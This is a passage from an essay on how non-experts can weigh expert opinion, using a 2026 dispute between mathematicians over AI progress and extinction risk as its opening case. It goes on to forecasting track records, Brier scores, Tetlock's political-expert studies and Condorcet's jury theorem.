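A current dispute is harder to sort out because some of the claims do fall within the speakers' expertise. In July 2026, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years and had stopped taking graduate students. At the end of his prize lecture, he suggested that AI would soon propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs (Freiberger and Thomas, *ICM 2026*, 2026). He also told the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that there was a good chance AI would lead to human extinction.

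Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton professor known for his work on partial differential equations, rejects both the prediction that AI will soon kill everyone and Tsimerman's predictions about mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he calls Tsimerman's predictions equally irresponsible, particularly because they demoralise young mathematicians.

Both are outstanding mathematicians, but they are making several different kinds of claim.

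| Claim | Who makes it | Knowledge it requires | Does his expertise cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI proof about distances between points is correct | Tsimerman | Research mathematics | Yes |
| AI will soon be better than mathematicians at all of mathematics | Tsimerman | Mathematics and the likely pace of AI progress | Partly |
| There is a good chance that AI will cause human extinction | Tsimerman | AI, security, politics and forecasting | Very little |
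| AI solved a much weaker version of a famous problem about fluids | Klainerman | The equations of fluid flow | Yes |
| Mathematicians will still be needed to choose questions and invent concepts | Klainerman | Mathematics and the likely pace of AI progress | Partly |
| Predictions that AI will soon kill everyone are irresponsible | Klainerman | AI, security, politics and forecasting, plus a moral judgement | Very little |

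According to Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, and Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who checked the result. He had thought of the same approach himself but gave it up because it would take too long. His expertise therefore covers his claim that the model did something difficult.

Klainerman is equally qualified to speak about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the problem of whether the equations can break down. Klainerman (2026), in *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete*, explains that the model showed they can only for a fluid stirred by a specially designed outside force. The official statement of the problem allowed such a solution, which he thinks it should not have done. He had written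 about the unforced equations more than 25 years earlier. An outsider has strong reason to accept his account of what the model proved, and good reason to take seriously his opinion that the result reveals little about real fluids.

Forecasting what AI will do next is a hybridized question, meaning that it takes expertise from more than one field. Mathematicians know what proving theorems and inventing concepts involve, but this doesn't tell them how fast AI will improve. Greg Burnham, who tests AI systems at the research group Epoch AI, says in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that mathematicians sometimes comment on what the systems can do now without trying to work out the trajectory. Tsimerman does look at the trajectory. He points out that people first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it might win contests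 but would never do research. That is a reasonable argument, but Fields Medals aren't awarded for skill at extending trends. Yu Deng, who won the medal on the same day, expects AI to handle technical details while people supply new theories, so the medals can't settle which of them is right.

Klainerman's case against superhuman AI takes him further outside his field, into AI research, biology and the philosophy of mind. He argues that systems which improve themselves do so only within frameworks that people designed, and that nobody can say what a machine would have to optimise to discover calculus or general relativity. He compares the task with creating life from simple chemicals, which biologists have failed to do in seventy years even though they can make many of the parts. He also doubts that the mind can be reduced to physical processes. The comparison with biology seems weak, since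 the difficulty of building a cell from simple chemicals shows little about the difficulty of improving software that already works.

Neither Tsimerman nor Klainerman has much special authority on extinction, though Tsimerman has done some work on it. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI might kill all or almost all of humanity into five categories, with examples. They wrote it to show that such events are possible and avoidable, but you can't tell from a list of possible events how probable they are. Klainerman spends most of his essay on whether superhuman AI will arrive, and only a few lines on what might happen if it did. Rejecting a forecast of extinction also requires judging how likely extinction is, so Klainerman needs expertise in that as much as Tsimerman does.

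Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, is more cautious about his own expertise. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute for mathematical work on AI safety even though he is no expert on the risk. He describes debates like the one over AI risk as having layers: the objections that occur to everyone, the standard replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. Until recently, he says, his own objections to worrying about AI were the kind that make informed people roll their eyes. Listeners can test someone speaking outside their field by checking whether that person knows the standard replies to their own argument.

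### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Alvin Goldman's paper *Experts* lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past results.

A layperson usually cannot check an expert's arguments, because they are normally full of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only people with the relevant expertise can judge to be true or false. He suggests that laypeople look for indirect signs instead. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections, and the other has no reply, the first probably has the better case. But a quick, confident speaker can give this impression without being right, so the sign is more useful in written exchanges, where slow thinkers have time to answer and readers can see which objections went unanswered.

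Other experts' agreement counts for more if they formed their opinions separately. Goldman warns that followers who believe whatever their teacher believes add no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

Goldman counts degrees, professional posts and other people's assessments of the expert as credentials. These are useful for ruling people out but help less with ranking those who remain, as the academics who predicted the keyboard experiment illustrate. They also apply only to the subject they were given for.

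Experts' interests can be easier for an outsider to assess than their arguments, and are sometimes measurably linked to their conclusions. In *Evaluation of Conflict of Interest in Economic Analyses of New Drugs Used in Oncology*, Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999) compared 44 studies of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Nine of the 24 studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions (38%), compared with one of the 20 funded by drug companies (5%).

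The likelihood ratio shows how much this should matter to a reader. Suppose that half the drugs were really worth the money. Since 95% of the company studies were favourable, even if every good drug got a favourable report, at least 90% of the bad ones must have got one too. A favourable company study would then be at most 1.1 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, and hardly worth reading for its conclusion. For a favourable nonprofit study, the ratio could be as high as 4. (Companies may pay only for studies of drugs that they expect to do well, in which case the comparison is too harsh on them.)

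Tsimerman and Klainerman have interests too. Tsimerman announced on the day he received his medal that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and people who work on a danger have some reason to think it serious. But he published his paper on extinction the year before, so the job is unlikely to have caused the belief. Klainerman has spent his career in a profession that Tsimerman expects to lose much of its purpose, so it would be natural for him to hope Tsimerman is wrong. These interests don't show that either man is mistaken, but they matter to a listener who can only take their word.

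Goldman thinks past results may be the best evidence of all. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse for a certain place on a date decades away, laypeople can't check her calculations, but on the day anybody there can look up and see whether she was right. Fileva is doubtful, since laypeople mostly can't find out an expert's record. She adds that if the records showed which side was right, experts would presumably change sides themselves. She also considers the reply that experts may feel obliged to decide on the reasons alone, leaving outsiders free to use evidence that experts ignore. How useful a record is depends on whether anyone kept it and how they scored it.

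### Whether only an expert can recognise an expert

Checking a record raises the same difficulty as defining experts by their reliability, because you seem to need the expert's knowledge to find out whether she has been right. Worsnip attributes this objection to the philosophers Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen. The eclipse shows that it doesn't apply everywhere. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), Nguyen restricts it to what he calls cognitive islands. A subject is an island if non-experts can't test for expertise in it and it isn't connected to another subject where they can. Car repair is not an island, because any driver can tell whether the car starts. Moral wisdom may well be one, since people with bad moral judgement are likely to choose bad advisers and then take their advice as confirmation.

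Elizabeth Anderson replies that laypeople can often manage with simple public criteria. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) ranks people by their expertise on a scientific question, from those without scientific training, through scientists in unrelated fields and scientists with relevant skills such as statistics, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders. It also lists signs that somebody is untrustworthy, including conflicts of interest, past misleading statements, avoiding review by other scientists, and repeating claims without answering refutations. The layperson should also find out whether the researchers agree. Anderson thinks that anyone with a secondary education and internet access can do this for climate change.

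The ladder would have worked in Pauling's case. A reader in 1970 who knew nothing about vitamins could have found out that he was a chemist and that researchers who ran clinical trials were mostly unconvinced. Fileva likewise tells laypeople to rely on institutional signs such as the highest level of training in the subject, a job in it, and prizes from others who work in it. She accepts that these signs will sometimes fail. The self-taught mathematician Ramanujan was a genius before any institution recognised him, but a stranger would have had no good reason to believe it.

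As Worsnip observes, most of Anderson's criteria are signs of status, so her reply will not persuade somebody who believes that scientific institutions promote only researchers who affirm climate change. That person would see a long list of professors as a symptom of the problem. It is probably best to start with something the doubter can check. Climate scientists use much of the same physics as weather forecasters, and anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. In Nguyen's terms, climate science is connected to the mainland. This doesn't prove that the climate models are right, but it makes it harder to believe that the whole profession is incompetent.

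The other limit is that the ladder needs a recognised field at the top. Clinical researchers could be consulted about vitamin C, but the probability that AI will cause human extinction has no degree or licence attached to it, and no record of similar events to show whose judgement is good. We can still use Anderson's criteria to tell that a number theorist or a specialist in fluid equations is speaking outside his field, but not to identify who has the relevant expertise.

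### Separating facts from values

An expert's advice on her own subject may also depend on judgments outside it. Fileva imagines a patient, Ana, whose oncologist recommends chemotherapy after cancer treatment. It would reduce the chance of the cancer returning by 10 percent, but it would cause nausea, anaemia and hair loss, and keep her away from work for several months, which would set back her career. The oncologist is an expert on those effects, but whether the lower risk is worth the harms depends on what matters to Ana. A retired man of 75 with the same illness might sensibly choose differently.

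Ana should ask the oncologist what "10 percent" means. Suppose her risk of recurrence without chemotherapy is 30%. If "10 percent" means ten percentage points, the treatment lowers the risk to 20% and prevents one recurrence for every ten patients treated. If it means a tenth of the risk, the treatment lowers it only to 27% and prevents one for every 33. Ana should accept the oncologist's answer, but she has to decide for herself whether a recurrence would be more than 10 times, or more than 33 times, as bad as the treatment, because medical training can't tell her that.

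Policy advice often combines factual questions with questions about values. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could estimate how far a lockdown would reduce infections. But they were not experts on its effects on employment or on people living alone, and they had no special authority on how to weigh those harms against the infections. Worsnip gives the example of an economist who knows which policies will raise national income most, but not whether a country should care more about income or equality. He considers it a form of trespassing when such experts also claim authority over the values, and thinks this makes people resent experts.

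Some apparent disputes between experts shrink once you separate questions of fact from questions of value. Fileva cites a survey by the economist Victor Fuchs, who found that economists broadly agreed on factual questions but split almost evenly on questions that involved values. Much of what looks like disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about what is fair, on which a layperson's opinion counts as much as an economist's.

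Some value judgements are within an expert's authority. Physicists are right to prefer a clumsy theory that fits the evidence to a beautiful one that doesn't, because caring about truth is part of their job. In other cases, only one judgement is reasonable. If a painless injection without side effects would save a man's life, his doctor can recommend it without first asking whether he wants to live.

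Klainerman's word "irresponsible" also combines two claims. The first is that Tsimerman is more confident than the evidence allows, a factual claim that Klainerman's expertise partly covers. The second is that a famous mathematician shouldn't discourage students with a forecast that may be wrong, which is a moral view. One could argue instead that if Tsimerman sincerely expects the profession to disappear, he should warn students before they spend years preparing for it.

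### A checklist

Before you let somebody's opinion move you far, it helps to ask:

1. What exactly is the claim, and which parts of it are about facts and which about values?
2. What evidence and skills does each factual part require?
3. Has this person trained or worked in those subjects, or worked closely with someone who has?
4. Do they know the standard replies to their own argument, and do they answer them?
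5. What do people who work on the question every day think of their opinion?
6. What do they stand to gain or lose, and did they hold the opinion before they had that interest?
7. Have claims of this kind ever come out true or false in a way that outsiders could see?

If you can't find good answers to questions 3 and 4, the opinion deserves the same weight as any intelligent person's, however famous the speaker is.

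## What a track record establishes

The last question on the checklist is whether outsiders have ever been able to see claims of this kind turn out true or false. If they have, you can score the people who made the claims. A score tells you more than a general impression, because people remember striking predictions and forget the rest. If an economist is famous for predicting the crash of 2008, you can't tell how much weight to give that until you know how many other crashes she has predicted.

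### Scoring a forecaster

Start by collecting every prediction of hers that events have since settled, including the dull ones. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* did this for MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, which had named 40 technologies as coming breakthroughs. Ten to fifteen years later, only four of them had passed $10 billion in sales. Someone who remembered only those four would think the magazine had remarkable foresight. (Sales are a crude test, and some of the others may yet succeed.)

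An expert's track record should be based on what she wrote at the time, because people misremember their own forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting political experts' predictions. Many of them later claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book. Predictions too vague to settle, such as a warning that tensions will rise, should be left out, with a note of how many there were.

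Then work out her Brier score. For each prediction, take the probability she stated, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Her score is the average:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% and is right nine times in ten misses by 0.1 on nine predictions and by 0.9 on one, so her score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10, or 0.09. (Some tournaments use Brier's original version, which adds up the errors on both possible answers and so doubles every score.)

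Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. Suppose she says 90% and is right only 70% of the time. She scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% to everything. If she had said 70% on the same questions, she would have scored 0.21. In general, if she gives a set of predictions the same probability p, and a fraction f of them come true, her average score is

f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

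The second term measures poor calibration, and it is zero when her stated probabilities match how often her predictions come true. You can check calibration directly by grouping her predictions by stated probability and seeing what share of each group came true. You need a long list for this, since you can learn very little from a group of five predictions.

Good calibration isn't enough. In the example of Alice the weather forecaster, it rained on 24 days out of 60. Somebody who said 40% every day would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but he would never help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Alice was slightly overconfident when she said 75%, but she scores a better 0.146 because she could tell many of the wet days from the dry ones.

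A score also needs a baseline. In a town where it rains one day in twenty, you can score 0.0475 by saying 5% every day, so a forecaster who scores 0.05 there has added nothing. In politics, a good baseline is often the prediction that things will stay as they are. Where no baseline is obvious, it helps to compare her with other people who answered the same questions, since anyone can get a low score by choosing easy ones.

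If an expert only says yes or no, her record should count the claims that turned out true separately from those that turned out false. Suppose that 40 of 100 settled claims were true, and that she said yes to 32 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones. Of her 44 yeses, 32 were right, or 73%, but that share depends on how many of the 100 claims were true. It is better to use her likelihood ratio, which is 4 because she said yes to 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones.

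### How many predictions it takes

Suppose you want to know whether a forecaster gets 70% or 60% of her yes-or-no calls right. Over 20 calls, a 70% forecaster would get 14 right on average, and a 60% forecaster would get 12. But a 60% forecaster will get 14 or more right a quarter of the time by luck. A result of exactly 14 is only about 1.5 times as likely from a 70% forecaster as from a 60% one, so if you started at even odds, you should now be about 61% confident that she is a 70% forecaster.

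To be more certain, you can set two requirements, as statisticians often do. You accept at most a 5% chance of mistaking a 60% forecaster for a better one, and you want at least an 80% chance of recognising a 70% forecaster when you meet one. The number of calls you need is then

n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142

The square roots measure how much luck spreads each forecaster's results, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve with 5% and 20% of cases above them. With 142 calls, you would pick out anyone who got at least 95 right. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time would do that about one time in twenty, and one who is right 70% of the time about four times in five.

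Large differences show up much sooner. Under the same two requirements, eight calls are enough to tell someone who is right 90% of the time from someone who is guessing, if you insist on at least seven right answers. Comparing two people takes more calls because you have to estimate both their rates. If one gets 70% right and the other 60%, and they answer different questions, you need about 280 calls from each.

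The predictions also have to be independent. An analyst who said in 2007 that banks would fail in ten countries made something closer to one prediction than to ten, because a single crisis decided all ten outcomes.

Few public figures have made close to 140 predictions that are precise enough to score. Those who become famous for a handful of correct ones may have been lucky. If 1,000 people with no skill each make ten calls at even odds, about one of them will get all ten right. Well-known pundits also have little reason to let anyone score them. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that a pundit who enters a tournament against ordinary people gains nothing by winning, because everyone expects it, and has a good chance of losing.

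### Whether the field lets anyone earn a record

When a person's own record is too short to judge her by, you can still ask whether people in her line of work get the chance to become good at it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this question from opposite sides in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders and admired their intuition. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. The two expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed.

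"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some signs indicate what will happen next, and people must have the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Firefighting meets both conditions. A building about to collapse probably gives early signs, and a commander who misreads them soon finds out. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem, rather than choosing between two plans as the researchers had expected. The commanders could do this because more than ten years of fires had taught them what to recognise. Similarly, experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot a dangerous infection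 before blood tests showed it. At first they could not explain how, but when researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses described signs they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Picking stocks fails the first condition. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader can therefore practise for thirty years with daily feedback and still not learn to pick stocks, because there is hardly anything to learn.

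A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but good play pays off over time, so players can learn it. Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease he had predicted.

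In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) had already tried to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. He noticed that researchers who studied decision-making had mostly looked at people such as clinical psychologists, who judge human behaviour, while those who studied thinking had looked at people such as physicists, whose subject matter is stable. He sorted professions by what earlier studies had found.

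| What the studies found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real skill | Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, and judges of livestock, soil and grain |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, intelligence analysts, college admissions officers, and people who select staff |
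| Skill at some tasks but not others | Physicians, nurses, auditors |

The professions with real skill tend to have predictable subject matter and good feedback. A grain inspector can find out what was in the sack, but an admissions officer never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done. The list is more than thirty years old, and a profession's place on it can change as its methods improve.

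Kahneman and Klein think that most professions belong in the last row. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Auditors are better at checking accounts receivable than at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company's products will sell but not whether its shares are underpriced. So if you look up an expert's record, or her profession's, it should be for the task you are asking about.

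You can't tell from her confidence which tasks those are. Kahneman and Klein found that people can't reliably tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. They added that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, such as engineers, seem to know their limits better. That may be why the Swiss emergency doctors' own difficulty ratings gave some hint of which diagnoses would turn out wrong.

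In the less predictable fields, a simple formula often does better than a professional. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared the two. The formula did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no clear difference. When the signs are weak, a formula has the advantage of using them the same way every time.

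The two conditions apply to intuition, but experts also make predictions by calculation. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse in 2090 will get no feedback on it, but she uses laws that people have tested on thousands of earlier eclipses. A long-range claim deserves more trust if it follows from a theory with a good track record.

### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's study of political forecasting is the best-known test of experts in a field with weak regularities and slow feedback. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Most of the experts had doctorates, and on average they had worked in their field for 12 years. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. The experts divided ten points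 among the three according to how likely they thought each one was.

The experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* did barely better than if they had given each of three possible outcomes a one-third chance. They did worse than a simple rule that recent trends would continue, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. Experts with more experience did no better than those with less, and specialists did no better on their own subject than experts from other fields. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when the experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that would earn a Brier score of 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

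Thinking style did make a difference. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they explained everything with one big idea, and foxes if they combined many small ones. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When a result surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount Bayes' theorem required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-term forecasts within their own field. Experts with the biggest media profiles also tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock thinks this is because broadcasters prefer guests who tell a confident story. So the political experts you hear most often are probably not the best forecasters.

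The people who matched the specialists in the study were experts in other subjects. The closest to untrained forecasters were undergraduates at Berkeley, and Collins calls their results "truly woeful". Many people have nevertheless taken the study to show that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's, and even Kahneman and Klein wrote that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

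Tetlock also didn't test the questions on which experts agree. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that the study left out questions that experts would find too easy, such as whether an economy would grow by a million percent. Experts can't do very well as a group on questions that divide them, whatever else they know. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, and that the study had not tested their core findings. That seems right, although, as the economist Robin Hanson replied, somebody would still have to check how good those findings are.

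Kahneman and Klein conclude instead that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They argue that no one could have foreseen the twentieth century, since it would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. Their argument is convincing for a whole century but seems too strong for Tetlock's questions. The statistical models could not have beaten the experts so clearly if nothing in the data had helped to predict the outcomes.

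During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving the European Union. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that this was a somewhat dangerous misreading. He said it was dangerous to ignore the experts completely, though he didn't claim they would be right about Brexit. He thinks political experts are very good at asking useful questions and imagining what might happen, but mistakenly act as if they were equally good at forecasting.

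### Experts and laypeople on the same questions

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared experts with laypeople more directly. In April 2020, the researchers asked 140 British experts, mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 other British people to estimate four numbers. For each number, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

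| What they predicted for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Median expert | Median layperson | Experts whose range held the outcome | Laypeople whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected people, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected people, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

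If people had been well calibrated, 75% of the ranges would have contained the outcome. The experts fell far short of that, and the laypeople did much worse. Laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test did only a little better than the other laypeople.

The experts' knowledge of their field helped them most on questions that were already partly answered. They did much better than the public on fatality rates, probably because some of them had seen early estimates. Their advantage was smallest on the number of deaths, which was the closest of the four to a pure forecast.

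The study has limits. The researchers found their experts through social media, only 19 of them were epidemiologists, and most were presumably answering off the top of their heads. One wrong assumption about the virus could also have made all four answers wrong. But specialists who thought about it for longer also gave ranges that were too narrow. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey of 18 American infectious disease modellers in mid-March 2020. Together they gave an 80% chance that the US would have reported between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by 29 March. The actual figure was 139,061, which was higher than the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 modellers.

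Social scientists had a harder time beating the public. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, invited teams of researchers to predict monthly changes in American society, including life satisfaction, support for each political party and bias against Black and Asian Americans. They gave each team more than three years of past data on 12 measures. At first, 86 teams made forecasts for the year from May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them new, made forecasts for the remaining six months.

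The researchers compared these forecasts with three simple methods: using the historical average, extending a straight line, and assuming that each month would differ from the last by a random step. The teams clearly beat all three methods on only one of 12 measures in the first round, and on five in the second, when they had data from the start of the pandemic. In the first round, the researchers also gave the past data to 802 members of the public. The social scientists were more accurate than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight.

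Teams did slightly better if they had published research on the topic, and previous experience in forecasting tournaments also helped. Teams that used the past data did better than the roughly half that relied on theory or intuition. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that social scientists learn to explain what has already happened, and that findings about individuals in a laboratory may not generalize well to a whole country. The first year of a pandemic was also an unusually bad time to test anyone's forecasts. In the first round, the teams made larger errors for the first six months, when many measures shifted suddenly, than for the next six.

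### Newer tests

Overconfidence also appears among people whose work depends on judging uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Those judgements would score 0.33 by the formula above, so the officials would have done better by saying 50%. They were particularly prone to believing things that were false. Two minutes of training improved their results significantly, which suggests that much of the problem was a bad habit in expressing confidence rather than a lack of knowledge.

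Intelligence analysts seem to have the opposite fault when they write real reports. Recchia and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,500 forecasts from such reports, which found the analysts underconfident. The study suggested that one reason might be that analysts have to answer for their forecasts. If so, it matters whether an expert is writing something her superiors will check or just filling in a survey.

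Researchers have also tested whether general forecasting skill can replace knowledge of a subject. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters (people selected for very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments) and subject experts to discuss and predict dangers to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions settled by the middle of 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. With only 38 questions, some of them related, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. The result still suggests that careful forecasters without special knowledge can be about as accurate as specialists on questions a few years ahead.

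Human forecasters have had mixed results against computer models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises three earlier studies of respiratory diseases, in which people tended to beat the models at predicting cases. But in the two studies that covered COVID-19 deaths, a combination of several models beat the combined human forecasts. So you can't assume that either experts or formulas will always win, even within the same epidemic.

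### From short questions to long ones

Forecasters have earned most of their records on questions that resolved within a few years. The tournament that produced the first superforecasters ran from 2011 to 2015 and mostly asked about events more than a month and less than a year away. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A good score there shows that someone can tell a 30% chance from a 70% chance, but it is very little evidence of whether she can tell 1% from 0.1%, a difference that matters for rare disasters.

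That difference barely affects the Brier score. If the true chance is 1% and she says 0.1%, her error worsens her score by an average of 0.00008 per question. A long record of forecasts about rare events doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated dangers a 1% chance, a second gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. That result had a 37% chance if the first forecaster was right and a 90% chance if the second was, so it favours the second by only about 2.5 to 1.

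Some of what makes people good at short-range questions is also less useful on long-range ones. In the tournament of 2011 to 2015, forecasters who updated more often tended to be more accurate. A forecaster can also update often on a question about the year 2100, but she won't find out in time whether it made her more accurate. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that calibration training carries over only modestly from one subject to another, although he thinks it is too extreme to say it doesn't carry over at all.

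Skill doesn't carry over perfectly even when the questions stay the same. Grossmann and colleagues found that a team's accuracy in the first round predicted its accuracy in the second on 11 of the 12 measures, but the link was weak, at about 0.26 where 1 would be perfect. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second.

A track record is an especially limited guide to unprecedented events, because experts tend to be better at predicting more of the same. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* checked predictions that drug experts in Finland had made between 2009 and 2011. The experts had found it easier to foresee that existing trends would continue, such as rising drug use, than to foresee changes in which drugs people preferred. Someone can build an excellent record over decades by predicting that things will stay roughly as they are, and still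 fail to foresee a major change.

A strong short-term record still gives you some reason to trust a person's opinion on a long-term question. She has probably learned to start from how often similar things have happened, to put numbers on her opinions, and to change her mind when she should. It seems reasonable to update a little on her opinion, perhaps with a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2, much as you would for someone who is generally intelligent.

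A poor record for experts doesn't show that you would do better. In the studies that included untrained people, those people did about as well as the experts or worse, and the public's COVID-19 forecasts were less accurate and more overconfident than the experts'. Sometimes experts fail because the question is hard. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* argues that there are deep reasons to expect both people and algorithms to predict individual lives poorly. If experts fail on questions like that, an outsider will probably fail too.

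The sensible response to a poor record is to correct the expert's number, as with Alice's forecasts. When one of Tetlock's political experts says 90%, it makes sense to believe 70%, unless you know something she doesn't. Over many such predictions, 70% of which come true, you would average a score of 0.21 and the expert 0.25, where lower is better. A listener who distrusted experts so much that he said 10% each time would average 0.57.

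## Counting experts who agree or disagree

A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask a second doctor, and a reader who wonders about vaccines can find thousands of immunologists who agree with one another. How much the extra opinions add depends mostly on how the experts formed them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote reaches the right answer. Take an odd number of people, n, who vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's error makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right whenever more than half the voters are, so you add up the probabilities of all those results:

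P(majority is right) = Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.216 and the probability that exactly two are is 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Larger groups do better:

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
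|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% | under 0.1% |

If each voter is more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Similarly, most of the British public's estimates of COVID-19 infections were far too low, so asking another 2,000 similar people would not have helped.

Once the votes are in, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin. A yes from a voter who is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a no from an equally accurate voter cancels it. Eleven votes to none is therefore as strong as 56 to 45, and from an even prior either should make you about 99% confident. A vote of 51 to 50 should leave you 60% confident, the same as a single yes vote.

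Most people would trust the 11 to 0 result much more than the 56 to 45 one, and with real experts they'd be right. The calculation assumes you already know that each voter is right 60% of the time. But a 56 to 45 split among 101 specialists suggests that the question is harder than you thought and that each of them is closer to guessing.

### When experts copy one another

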